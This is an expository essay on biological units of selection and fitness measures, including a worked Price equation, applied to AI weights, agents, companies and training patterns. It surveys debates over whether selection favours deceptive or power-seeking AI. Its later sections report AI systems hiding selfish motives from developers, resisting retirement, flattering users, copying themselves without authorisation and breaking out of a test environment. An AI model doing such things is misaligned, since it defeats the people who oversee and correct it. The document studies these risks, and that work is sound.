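# Units of selection and measures of fitness among AI systems

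## What a unit of selection is and what fitness measures

Natural selection is the process by which some variants in a population become more common than others because they survive or reproduce better and pass on the traits responsible. Since Charles Darwin described it in plants and animals, biologists and philosophers have argued about which entities it acts on, with candidates including genes, cells, organisms, colonies and species. An entity is a unit of selection if differences in success among entities of its kind change the makeup of later populations. Fitness is an entity's expected success in contributing to later generations, and a fitness figure is meaningful only when it is clear what it counts and over what period.

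Several writers have applied these ideas to artificial intelligence. Companies and hobbyists copy AI models, alter them, run some on a vast scale and abandon others, and AI systems now help design their successors. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, expects a form of evolution to emerge from this last practice, and cites earlier writers who feared that selection among AI systems could favour traits harmful to people. Judging these claims requires knowing what is supposed to be evolving. This is easy to answer for a deer, because one body carries one genome through one life and leaves a countable number of fawns. It is less clear what counts as an individual AI system or its offspring, so the distinctions that biologists drew for their awkward cases are needed from the start.

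### Lewontin's three conditions

Most later work starts from a short statement by a biologist at the University of Chicago. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population vary in form, physiology or behaviour (variation).
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
3. Parents and offspring resemble one another in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

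While all three principles hold, the population changes. The principles don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so the resemblance can come from culture as well as from genes. They also don't require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. The principles can also apply to units other than organisms. If "population" replaces "individual" in the list, the same three sentences describe one population growing relative to another within a species.

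Selection can act on the same gene at several levels, and in opposite directions. One of Lewontin's examples is a group of harmful genes in the house mouse. In a mouse with one copy of such a gene, sperm that carry it do better than sperm that lack it, so selection among sperm favors the gene. Mice with two copies die or are sterile, so selection among mice works against it. Selection among populations can also work against it, because a small population dies out if every mouse has two copies of a sterility gene.

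The third principle needs revising because, as Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, fitness itself need not be heritable. Suppose tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones in this generation, and height runs in families, but height makes no difference to anyone's success in the next generation. The population still grows taller. The trait has to be inherited, so heredity is better defined as the tendency of offspring to resemble their parents in traits that affect success. The resemblance can be weak. Godfrey-Smith requires only that parents and offspring be more alike than individuals drawn at random from the two generations.

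Contrary to common assumptions, he also holds that variation need not be random and sees no theoretically important line between natural and artificial selection. The theory therefore applies when an engineer modifies a model on purpose or a manager decides which version to keep, although selection may explain less of the outcome when the variation is already directed at a goal.

### Replicators, interactors and Lloyd's four questions

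Lewontin's conditions don't distinguish between the roles that entities can play in natural selection. The zoologist Richard Dawkins, who argued in the 1970s for looking at evolution from the gene's point of view, distinguished two, the replicator and the vehicle. A replicator is anything that leaves copies of itself. A vehicle is a fairly discrete thing that houses replicators and works like a machine for preserving and spreading them. *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005), the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens with the example of a deer herd. The swift deer in the herd are vehicles, and the genes that make them swift are replicators.

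David Hull, another philosopher, objected in 1980 that Dawkins had given the replicator two roles. It made copies of itself, and it also affected the world in ways that influenced whether the copies survived. Hull kept "replicator" for the first role, defining it as an entity that passes on its structure directly. For the second, he replaced "vehicle" with "interactor", an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, so that its success or failure makes replicators multiply at different rates. An interactor can exist at any level, from a single gene variant to a cluster of species. The lineage, a third kind of entity, evolves as a result.

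Being copied does not ensure that a replicator's line will continue. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection*, Lloyd recalls Dawkins's distinction between germ-line replicators, which may have an endless line of descendants, and dead-end replicators, which cannot. The DNA in a hen's wing is a dead-end replicator, even though cells copied it as faithfully as the DNA in her egg, which is a germ-line replicator.

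Lloyd argued in 1988 that two roles were too few, and that people who disagreed about "the" unit of selection were often answering different questions. She distinguishes four questions: what passes on its structure, what interacts as a whole with the environment, what benefits from the process in the long run, and what comes to show adaptations.

The question about adaptations is ambiguous because the word has a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, an adaptation is any trait that selection has made more common. Dark peppered moths spread when industrial pollution changed their surroundings, but dark moths already existed, and selection only changed the proportions. The beaks of Darwin's finches are adaptations in the stronger, engineering sense, because selection built up new shapes outside the original range. Dawkins holds that the long-run beneficiary is always the lineage of replicators,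 since genes can outlast the bodies that carry them.

Genes, organisms and colonies can fill different roles in selection. In *Units of Selection*, Suárez and Lloyd treat genes as the replicators for a trait such as eye colour, and the peppered moth as an interactor that shows an adaptation only in the weak sense. When a honeybee uses its barbed sting, it dies but protects the colony, so the colony shows the adaptation, while genes remain the replicators and, if Dawkins is right, the long-run beneficiaries. Lewontin's mouse gene comes close to being its own interactor in the contest among sperm.

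Lloyd thinks the most common mistake in this literature is to find an interactor at some level and infer that there are adaptations at that level too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, laboratory, field and breeding experiments have shown that selection among groups can change populations very effectively. So groups are interactors, but the experiments do not settle whether groups also have traits built up for the good of the group. It would be easy to make the same mistake with companies or model families.

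Godfrey-Smith does not accept this division. He has held since 2009 that "unit of selection" has one meaning, a member of a population that undergoes Darwinian change at the level in question, though populations can be Darwinian to different degrees. Suárez and Lloyd reply that biologists use the term to ask different questions, and that their own scheme adds detail to Lewontin's conditions without contradicting them. Separate questions are at least safer for entities that are copied in one place and interact with the world in another, because one can still find afterwards that two of the questions have the same answer.

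### Fitness as an expectation

Counting offspring is a flawed way to measure fitness because the count also depends on luck. If lightning kills one of two identical twins before it breeds, the survivor leaves more offspring even though both were equally well equipped. Defining fitness as the number of offspring would also make "the fittest leave the most offspring" true by definition, so it couldn't explain why some organisms leave more offspring than others.

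Susan Mills and John Beatty responded to this difficulty in 1979 with the propensity interpretation. They defined fitness as an organism's disposition to survive and reproduce in a given environment. Its actual number of offspring may not match that disposition, just as a run of tosses may not match a coin's chance of landing heads. The usual measure of fitness is the expected number of offspring, which is the sum of each possible number multiplied by its probability. *The Two Faces of Fitness* (Sober 2001) gives the example of an organism with a 0.5 chance of no offspring, a 0.25 chance of one, and a 0.125 chance each of two and of three. Its fitness is 0.875, even though it can only have a whole number of offspring.

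Measured fitness depends on the environment. Lewontin describes experiments in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let RNA molecules multiply in a test tube. With a chemical inhibitor present, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1 minutes. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so the mutant was fitter only with the inhibitor.

Even in a fixed environment, expected offspring is only one candidate measure of fitness, and others can rank the same entities differently. One reason is that some measures account for how fast entities reproduce. In an example from Godfrey-Smith, every individual of types A and B splits into exactly two, but A takes one day to split and B takes two. The types tie on offspring per individual, but A has a higher growth rate, multiplying by 2 each day while B multiplies by √2, or about 1.41. After ten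 days, one A has become 1,024 and one B has become 32.

Chance variation is another reason, because populations grow by multiplication. Sober borrows an example from Lewontin and Dan Cohen in which a population grows by a factor of 1.1 in nine years out of ten and shrinks to 0.3 of its size in the tenth. The population is virtually certain to die out, because the geometric mean of the ten factors (the tenth root of their product) is about 0.97. Their ordinary average is 1.02, which suggests growth of 2% a year. Out of many such populations, nearly all vanish, but a few become enormous and pull up the average size.

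The same effect can give two traits different expected shares of the next generation even when their expected numbers of offspring are equal. In Sober's version, there are two individuals of each type. Each A always has two offspring, while a single coin flip determines whether both Bs have one or both have three. The expected number in the next generation is four of each type, but A's expected share is the average of 4/6 and 4/10, or 0.533, and B's is 0.467. This happens because a share is a quotient, and the expected value of a quotient differs from the quotient of the expected values. The geometric mean number of offspring, which is 2 for A and about 1.73 for B, correctly predicts that the steadier trait gains in expected share.

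If each individual flips its own coin, the steady type still has an advantage, but a smaller one that fades as the population grows. The correction to fitness then depends on population size, even where the other members don't affect how an individual breeds. Sober concludes that fitness in such cases is not strictly a propensity of the organism. Most of this leaves the nonmathematical core of Mills and Beatty's idea intact, but fitness equals the expected number of offspring only in special circumstances.

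Measures of fitness also differ in their time horizon. A female with ten daughters and one with five daughters and five sons have the same number of offspring, but may have different numbers of grandoffspring, depending on the sex ratio around them. The geneticist John Thoday wanted to define fitness as the probability of having descendants in the very long run, and suggested a hundred million years. A trait can do best for many generations and then disappear, so short-term and long-term measures can rank traits differently. Sober sees no need to choose between them, since one baby may have the better chance of reaching 20 and another the better chance of reaching 60. Harris proposes a long-run measure for AI programs, the lineage exponent, which rates a program by how well its line of descendants does.

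Fitness also depends on which unit is being measured. An organism's genes may not all pass into the next generation together, so a gene's fitness need not equal that of the organism that carries it (Carvajal-Rodríguez, 2026, *Life as a Categorical Information-Handling System*).

### The Price equation

Lewontin's conditions specify roughly when a population will change. In 1970 the American theorist George Price published an identity that gives the size of the change and splits it into two parts, one due to some parents having more offspring than others and the other due to offspring not perfectly resembling their parents. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* makes clear that the identity requires only a mapping from "parents" to "offspring" between two collections of things. It has uses well outside biology.

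The derivation is short. Let parents of type $i$ make up a share $q_i$ of the population, with trait value $z_i$ and fitness $w_i$, here the number of offspring per parent in one generation. Let $\bar{z}$ and $\bar{w}$ be the population averages. The offspring of type $i$ have an average trait value of $z_i + \Delta z_i$, where $\Delta z_i$ is whatever change crept in during copying. Parents with above-average fitness contribute more than their share, so the offspring of type $i$ make up a fraction $q_i w_i/\bar{w}$ of the new generation. The change in the average trait is the new average minus the old one:

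$$\Delta\bar{z}=\sum_i q_i\frac{w_i}{\bar{w}}\,(z_i+\Delta z_i)-\sum_i q_i z_i$$

Collecting the terms in $z_i$ gives

$$\Delta\bar{z}=\sum_i q_i\left(\frac{w_i}{\bar{w}}-1\right)z_i+\sum_i q_i\frac{w_i}{\bar{w}}\,\Delta z_i$$

The first sum is a covariance, a measure of how far fitness and the trait go together, divided by average fitness. The second is the average copying change, weighted by fitness. So

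$$\Delta\bar{z}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}}+\frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

As *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) explains, the second term is weighted because a parent that reproduces little adds little to the average copying error, however badly it copies.

If half the members of a population have a trait, and carriers have a fitness of 3 while the rest have a fitness of 1, average fitness is 2. *The Price equation program* (2018) describes scoring a trait as 1 when present and 0 when absent, which makes the average score equal to the trait's frequency, here 0.5. The covariance is the average of fitness times trait score, 1.5, minus the product of the two averages, 2 × 0.5 = 1, which leaves 0.5. Dividing that by average fitness gives 0.25, so if copying were perfect, the trait's frequency would rise from 0.5 to 0.75.

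Suppose instead that 20% of the carriers' copies lose the trait. Carriers then have a copying change of −0.2, and they account for three quarters of the next generation, so the second term is 0.75 × (−0.2) = −0.15. The frequency rises from 0.50 to 0.60. A direct count gives the same result. If 100 carriers produce 300 copies and 100 non-carriers produce 100, and 60 of the carriers' copies lose the trait, then 240 of the 400 copies have it.

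If the loss rate were one third, selection and copying would cancel exactly and the frequency would stay at 0.50, even though carriers have three times the fitness. Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar case, from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which the trait is wealth. Richer individuals leave more offspring and wealth runs in families, with a heritability of 0.74, but children tend to be a little poorer than their parents. Selection raises average wealth by 0.11 units and inheritance lowers it by the same amount, so average wealth does not change even though all three of Lewontin's conditions hold.

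*Price's equation made clear* defines selection as the part of the change that comes from shifts in frequency, and transmission as everything else. The copying term is therefore a catch-all, which would include both a developer's deliberate improvement and a corrupted file.

The equation also can't predict later generations by itself, because it only rearranges figures we already have, and fitnesses and copying errors may differ in the next generation. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* discusses this limit for songs. Predicting further ahead requires added assumptions. For example, if the fitnesses in the worked example stayed at 3 and 1 and the loss rate at 20%, the trait would level off at a frequency of 0.70.

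The trait can be fitness itself. If copying is perfect, average fitness rises by the variance in fitness divided by average fitness. Harris derives this result, a discrete-time version of a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher, by treating fitness as the trait. In the example, average fitness would rise from 2.0 to 2.5. With the 20% loss it would reach only 2.2, and it can fall if copying changes a great deal. A two-level form of the equation covers groups within a population.

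### The parts of an AI product

Someone who uses an AI assistant deals with several things at once. The most basic are the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which are stored in a file that a computer can copy exactly. Training a model from scratch on broad data produces a base model, and training it further produces a fine-tune. A base model and everything derived from its weights form a model family. The model also receives instructions, which are text that comes before the user's own words and can change its task and manner without changing the weights. Instructions, training or a long conversation can also give the model a persona, which is a stable character.

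Many products add tools, such as a web browser, and a memory, which consists of stored notes that carry over from one session to the next. An agent instance is one running copy of a model with its own instructions, memory and tools. Thousands of instances can run from a single file of weights at once. The company that owns the weights pays for the computers and decides which models to run, sell or retire. Some companies publish the weights, which leaves part of that decision to outsiders.

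Almost all of these could fill some role. Weights look like replicators, since they are copied almost without error until somebody trains the copy further. So do instructions, which people paste, edit and pass along. An instance is a natural first guess for an interactor, since it does the work and gets it right or wrong. But customers often choose a product or a brand, in which case the company may be what interacts with the market as a unit. Most instances leave no descendants, like the DNA in the hen's wing. The exceptions are those whose notes another instance picks up, or whose outputs a developer uses to train another model (distillation). Traits passed on in these ways can cross from one lineage to another, which biologists would call horizontal transfer.

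There are several measures of fitness, just as there are several units of selection, and they can rank the same models differently. For example, model A might exist as a few closely guarded files but run in 10,000 instances around the clock, while model B has been downloaded 50,000 times but is seldom run. B has more copies of its weights, but A has a larger computing share, the fraction of available computing power that goes to it. A third model, C, might trail both and still have the most influence on later models, if developers train them mainly on its outputs.

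Harris stipulates that the unit of selection is a program and that its fitness is the amount of computing resources people allot to its descendants. In his model, the program alone determines what those descendants are like. This definition of fitness suits a world in which people control the computers and decide what runs on them. If copies spread without anyone's decision, nobody allots the resources, and fitness would have to measure something else, perhaps the number of copies that keep running.

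## Arguments over which AI entity is being selected

Nearly all writers who think AI is evolving start from Lewontin's three conditions: variation, differential fitness and heredity. These conditions seem easy for AI to meet, but the writers disagree about which entity meets them.

### Agents, products and companies

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition among companies and militaries will favour AI agents that deceive people and seek power. His unit of selection is the agent. Agents could differ in their goals, their models of the world and their skill at planning. They would resemble earlier agents because developers customise old versions, and because agents may come to design or imitate other agents. Hendrycks calls this condition retention. In his account, even a model that a company trains from scratch meets it, since the company reuses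 architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Fitness is the degree to which an AI system propagates, which can mean that people copy or imitate it, or just that it becomes more common.

Conditions this loose apply to many things. In an appendix, Hendrycks lists ten evolving units, including scientific theories, legal systems, musical genres, car designs, computer programs and AI agents. Legal systems differ in their rules, people pass them on through education and practice, and the fairer and more efficient ones tend to survive. Car designs draw on earlier patents and blueprints, and reliable or economical ones sell more. Hendrycks adds that many evolving structures are not agents and that not all of them are dangerous. So the conditions alone don't show that selection will produce anything selfish, and the argument needs a closer look at what happens to agents.

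His examples, however, are often about other entities. One is the history of web browsers, in which he counts downloads as propagation. Google's Chrome spread, and in 2022 Microsoft issued the last version of Internet Explorer and turned to a new browser, Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. If browsers are the unit, Internet Explorer died out. If code is the unit, Chrome's code spread further than its download figures suggest, because a rival now distributes it. If companies are the unit, Microsoft survived by adopting a competitor's technology. Elsewhere in the paper, companies and countries that refuse to delegate to AI lose to those that delegate, and companies with weak designs copy stronger ones.

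The shift is easiest to see in the philosopher Maarten Boudry's restatement in *The Selfish Machine*, where the variation is among models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, the heredity runs from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and the companies with the best AIs win the race. Boudry accepts the argument up to this point, but all three conditions have to hold for one population, and here each concerns a different thing. In the Price equation, for instance, the covariance is between a parent's trait and the same parent's fitness. A company's success adds to a model's fitness only if it leads to more copies or descendants of that model, and a company may succeed for reasons that have little to do with its model's traits.

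In an invented example, company P runs 80 candid agents and 20 flattering ones, while company Q runs 20 candid and 80 flattering. Because users enjoy flattery, each company multiplies its flattering agents over a year by 1.2 times as much as its candid ones. P's business also doubles, perhaps because it has a better sales team. P ends the year with 160 candid agents and 48 flattering ones, and Q with 20 and 96. The flattering share rose within both companies, yet the candid share of all agents rose from 50% to about 56%, so whether flattery seems to be spreading depends on whether one looks within each company or at the whole population.

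None of this refutes Hendrycks. Success can pass from a company to its products and from products to the weights behind them, but whether it does so at each step is an empirical question. For example, he predicts that agents told "don't get caught breaking the law" will outperform agents told never to break it. The same weights can run under either instruction. If firms with the laxer instruction earn more and their rivals copy it, the instruction has spread, but the models may not have changed.

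Hendrycks's conclusion about selfishness also depends on the unit of selection. In the appendix he takes what he calls an information-centered view. On this view, a worker bee that dies defending the hive is altruistic as an individual but selfish as a carrier of information, because her relatives share much of that information. He accepts that selfishness in this sense doesn't always imply self-preservation. This concession is important for AI because all instances run from one file have the same weights. If selection preserves the weights, it could favour instances that shut down without resisting whenever that helps the file spread. The main concern would then be a model that resists retirement, rather than an individual agent that resists being switched off.

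### Patterns inside the model

Some writers look for the unit of selection inside the model. Turtel, in *Darwin's LLMs*, borrows Dawkins's broad definition of a replicator and writes that AI models "are–or embed–replicators". If models are replicators, the unit is the whole file of weights. If they embed replicators, the unit is some pattern within the weights, which could survive even if training changed the rest of the file.

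Turtel's main scenario fits the first option. Developers around the world run millions of slightly different experiments and fine-tunes, and one of the resulting models might happen to learn to back itself up in secret. Turtel compares this with a theory that viruses began when genetic material repeatedly broke free of cells. Unlike a virus, which had to wait for a lucky mutation, a model could notice an opening and would know how to copy itself. The models vary and differ in success, and exact copies would keep the tendency to copy themselves. But because exact copies add no new variants, selection could only sort the models that escaped, not improve on them, unless something kept changing the copies.

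Turtel also observes that Anthropic researchers have found one model passing tendencies to another through training data, which fits the second option, that selection acts on patterns. Nobody copies the first model's file in such a case, so the file can't be what replicates. Patterns are hard to track, though. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes, which lets biologists separate the effect of one gene from that of its neighbours. When an engineer copies a file of weights, every pattern in it is copied too, so a pattern may become common only because it shares a file with useful ones.

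Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, avoid some of this difficulty by looking at selection during training. Their unit is the cognitive pattern, which is something in a model's computation, such as a motivation, that influences its behaviour in certain contexts. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to high-scoring behaviour, so some patterns gain influence over the model and others lose it. We should therefore expect an AI to have patterns that lead to behaviour that causes those patterns to be selected. A pattern's success is measured by its influence over what the AI does in deployment, regardless of how many copies of the model file exist.

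Selection may therefore leave open the most important question, which is what motivates the AI a developer ends up with. An AI that wants high scores for their own sake will behave well in training, as will one that has an unrelated long-term aim and behaves well to keep its influence. An AI with a patchwork of habits and no overall aim may do so too. If all three behave alike, they are equally fit, and which one the developer gets depends on which pattern training tends to produce. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that AIs that behave almost identically in training can produce radically different results in deployment. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out reflection. An AI that thinks over its motives and revises them has changed without any selection, and a Price equation would put that change in the copying term.

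Cognitive patterns meet Lewontin's conditions only in part. They vary, and some gain influence while others lose it, but they fit the heredity condition poorly because they have no offspring. A pattern persists from one training update to the next, becoming stronger or weaker, which is closer to growth than to reproduction.

The engineer Eric Drexler describes training similarly and draws a reassuring conclusion from it. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* quotes with approval his claim that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures" and not on whole systems that have to survive. Dalla Riva's *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) instead takes whole trained models as the unit of selection. The two claims may concern different stages, since a training run adjusts parameters while a company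 choosing what to release compares finished models.

### Adapters and merges as genetic material

People can detach and share parts of a model that are larger than a single pattern. These parts are important to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. Viktor Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Luc Steels is an AI researcher, and Eörs Szathmáry co-wrote a standard book on the major transitions in evolution. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They propose, among other things, that regulators treat model variants as genetic material.

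Two techniques give the comparison with genes a literal basis. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a large model behaves without changing the model's own weights. A merge combines the weights of two or more models into a new model. According to *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a detailed summary of the paper in The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues think such techniques let AI systems keep useful changes and recombine them. Systems could also store what they learn in a form that their successors inherit. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance, which plays at most a minor role in animals.

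An adapter fits the role of replicator well, because people copy it as a file, retrain it into new versions, and make more use of the versions that work well. But it does nothing alone, so the interactor is the assembled system of base model, adapter, instructions and tools. An adapter may therefore fail because fewer people use the base model it was made for. A merged model has several parents, perhaps in unequal proportions, so anyone measuring the parents' fitness must first decide how to divide the credit among them.

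Müller and colleagues think that teams of agents and groups of models are beginning to function as higher-level units, and they suggest that evolvable AI could change what the units of evolution are. They also say that AI has yet to cross two thresholds, because people still maintain the machines and deployment policy still limits open-ended evolution. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to the same journal, Rana and Singh (2026) ask regulators to assess the agentic system around a model as well as the model's own abilities. This shifts attention from the replicator to the interactor, which seems right for judging whether copying could become uncontrolled, because a file of weights can't start a server by itself.

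One proposed safeguard is to keep records of where adapters and merges come from and to review them before reuse, which addresses what passes between generations. Another is to require human approval before a system deploys or hosts itself, which addresses the copying.

### A human and an AI as one unit

Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, propose a unit of selection that is only partly artificial. They argue that as people and AI come to depend on each other, the two could begin to function as one individual, with selection acting on the combination. They model this on a major evolutionary transition, in which separate units join into a larger one. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares the idea to the fusion of two microbes that produced the first complex cells, and says it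 is still speculative.

For selection to act on pairs of people and AI systems, the pairs must differ in ways that affect their success, and children must inherit those differences. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, had already suggested how this might happen. A person and an AI device would keep adjusting to information from each other, with effects on fitness. When the person had a child, someone would copy the contents of the parent's device to the child's. Rainey takes what he calls an externalist view, on which outside circumstances can supply the heritable differences that a new level of selection requires. Here a custom among parents would supply them, without any new biology.

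The proposal passes the test in principle, but only if what parents pass to their children is the AI's stored contents, such as notes, preferences and conversation history. Developers replace models many times within a human generation, so a later model would have to read what the parent left. Large numbers of people also use the same model, so human-AI pairs would differ mainly in their stored contents. It is also doubtful that this would be a merger like the one in the first complex cells, whose partners had each reproduced independently beforehand. It could as easily count as a human lineage acquiring another channel of inheritance, somewhat as families hand down books.

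Fitness would then mean the number of children a pair raises, or how well those children do. A company could dominate the AI market without affecting this measure.

### Darwinian spaces

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's claim that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection, but argue that this settles little. Their framework comes from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book on Darwinian populations. He places evolving populations in an abstract space with one dimension for each feature that can make evolution more or less Darwinian. These features include how faithfully parents' traits are copied, how smoothly fitness changes with small changes in traits, and how far success depends on an individual's own qualities rather than luck.

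Paradigm cases, such as most animals, sit in one region of the space. Marginal cases sit elsewhere, satisfying some version of the conditions but lacking much of what makes selection powerful. Slime moulds, for example, have no clear division between reproductive cells and other cells, and empires grow at different rates without clear births. Boudry and Friederich say that most computer viruses reproduce without any source of variation. They also place AI towards the margin, for four reasons.

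The first is copying fidelity. Cells make about one error per 100,000 letters when they copy DNA, and proofreading and repair then remove nearly all of these. Selection needs copying that is accurate but not perfect. Digital copying can be so accurate that new variants have to come from somewhere else, and Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks doesn't say whether he expects them to come from errors or from designers. The complaint is strongest against treating weights as the unit, and weaker for prompts, which change whenever someone rewords them.

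Horizontal transfer also counts against AI in their view. Companies borrow from competitors, especially where some of them publish their work, so the branches of the family tree grow together and selection "loses traction". Müller and colleagues instead expect the borrowing of code to make AI evolve faster, and compare it to bacteria picking up resistance genes from other lineages. The two sides are considering different units of selection. Borrowing weakens the link between a whole model's success and what later models are like, but it is how an adapter or a piece of code reproduces. If bacteria are a guide, a great deal of borrowing is compatible with rapid adaptation when genes are treated as the unit of selection.

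Engineers can also replace an AI system's architecture outright, because they have some idea of what the new one will do, whereas organisms mostly change by small genetic steps. In the Price equation, these designed leaps fall under the copying term, so selection explains less of the change.

Boudry and Friederich mainly emphasize that people guide the variation and, more importantly, the selection. Biologists commonly call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, which makes house cats a doubtful case, since most choose their own mates. By this criterion, AI has so far been thoroughly domesticated. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. Lewontin's conditions hold for dogs as much as for wolves, but breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds became meek. Boudry and Friederich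 conclude that Hendrycks uses a minimal definition of natural selection to show that AI is evolving, but a narrower one, blind selection, to predict what it will become.

Hendrycks answers in his appendix that he sees little point in separating artificial from natural selection, because people nominally in control often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive. If someone selects an AI to make it more competitive, he is content to call that natural selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power both became safer in competitive markets. Customers wanted safety, regulators demanded it, and airlines that neglected it could be ruined, as the Lockerbie bombing helped to ruin Pan Am.

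Many faults are harder to notice than a plane crash, though, and buyers can't punish a fault they never discover. An assistant that flatters its users may even get better reviews for it. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is more opaque than aircraft and has a far wider range of uses. They also warn that domesticated does not mean safe, since an army could breed AI systems to kill. They claim only that human-controlled selection, which they call domestication, gives no general reason to expect selfishness. If AI systems went feral and copied themselves without supervision, Boudry and Friederich would share much of Hendrycks's alarm.

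Their argument is strongest for finished models that a company releases. It is less clear for units that many people pass on. Darwin recognised an intermediate case, unconscious selection, in which people favour certain animals without planning to change the breed. Users who repost a prompt because it amused them select in roughly this way, without choosing the overall result of their reposts.

### The exchange in PNAS

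Müller and colleagues criticised Boudry and Friederich in an April paper. Boudry answered with a letter to the journal, *Domesticated, not feral*, and a longer essay. Müller and colleagues responded in July, and Boudry then wrote a further essay. The dispute began over who controls copying. Müller and colleagues objected that Boudry and Friederich assume central control, whereas anyone can cheaply copy and alter a model whose weights are public. They argued that selection by so many users, hobbyists and competitors looks more like ecology than husbandry.

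Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that selection by many people is still breeding, even when they have no common plan. Thousands of farmers produced the crop varieties of the Middle Ages this way. People who want different things can also be expected to select AI for different traits, as they did with dogs, which makes a general drift towards dominance less likely. This argument is persuasive for traits on which tastes differ, but less so for traits that help a model get selected by almost any breeder, such as making a good impression on whoever is judging it.

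The April paper also pointed out that selection continues after release. A firm may select for docility, and then a platform may select for engagement or the ability to evade filters, and an adversary for offensive capability. Boudry agrees that this could do harm, but he thinks the harm would come from human purposes, as it did when tobacco companies made cigarettes more addictive. He objects to calling the results selfish because, like saying that poodle genes manipulate us into breeding fluffy dogs, it is possible but explains nothing further.

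Another objection was that developers breed AI for intelligence, whereas farmers breed animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't help them escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that selecting for intelligence will increase AI's ability to deceive people and evade their control. Boudry's counterexample is the chess computer, which developers have made far stronger than any grandmaster without making it harder to control. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, while an agent that writes code and uses the internet has many more ways to act on what it works out. The comparison therefore supports Boudry's point about desires better than his point about control.

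*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour. Such tests can miss rare disasters. If a model fails badly once in 10,000 tasks, a trial of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the problem, and the model would then fail about 100 times in a million tasks in use. Boudry grants the point but points out that breeders worked this way for thousands of years with no knowledge of genetics. However, an AI model can be copied exactly, so an undetected fault can spread much further than it could from one dog.

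Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry most about deception. They say that deception gives AI leverage over people whether it evolved or emerged from training, and that AI could use this leverage to gain the ability to copy itself with heritable variation. Boudry thinks current models only appear to deceive. The future numbers of a moth's genes depend on whether its wings mislead a bird, but in his view nothing about a deployed language model's propagation depends on whether it fools anyone.

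This is hard to reconcile with his earlier essay, which says that deception lowers a model's fitness because laboratories retrain models that show it. If they do, propagation does depend on deception, or at least on deception that somebody notices. A pattern that misleads people successfully would avoid this loss of fitness. Mallen and Shlegeris's cognitive patterns could therefore have the stake that Boudry finds missing, even if the model as a whole has none. He and Friederich can also reply that a model that hides its selfishness from breeders must already be selfish, so the deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. A Darwinian explanation would require the selfishness to build up over many generations without developers ever managing to select against it.

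The April paper described known agents as unable to replicate themselves fully, according to The Brighter Side of News. By July, Müller and colleagues cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or did so without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They grant that evolution didn't produce these abilities, but say they open the way to uncontrolled selection, which they call the ecosystem scenario. Boudry focuses on who sets the goals. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, which agents produce offspring depends largely on success on benchmarks chosen by people.

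Boudry also says in his later essay that AI systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed, and will sit idle until someone asks them for something. One of his readers brought up a July 2026 case in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The case counts against the claim that AI systems sit idle. It is weaker evidence of selection, which would require later systems to have inherited something from the agents that broke in.

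The remaining points are about policy. The April paper asked whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching. Boudry objected that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in the wild, which AI lacks. The three authors replied that they had meant that people knew the possible routes to a pandemic in advance and could have regulated them more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes. The three authors also appeal to the precautionary principle. Boudry answers that excessive caution about nuclear power has caused deaths, and that a ban on a genetically modified rice has led to stunted growth and blindness. Both sides nonetheless support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

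### Selection without reproduction

Lewontin wrote of parents and offspring, but several of the units proposed here have neither. A cognitive pattern can get stronger, a company can grow, and an AI service can take over more servers, all without having offspring. Hendrycks says that retention doesn't require reproduction, since ideas persist when people imitate them. Boudry and Friederich make a similar point more cautiously by treating empires as marginal cases.

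The Price equation works without births. Suppose two services use 1,000 servers each in January, and by December one uses 3,000 while the other still uses 1,000. If we treat each service in December as the successor of itself in January, their fitnesses over the year are 3 and 1, and the first service's share of servers rises from 50% to 75%. Any trait found only in the first service becomes more common, in the sense that more computing power is used to run a system with that trait.

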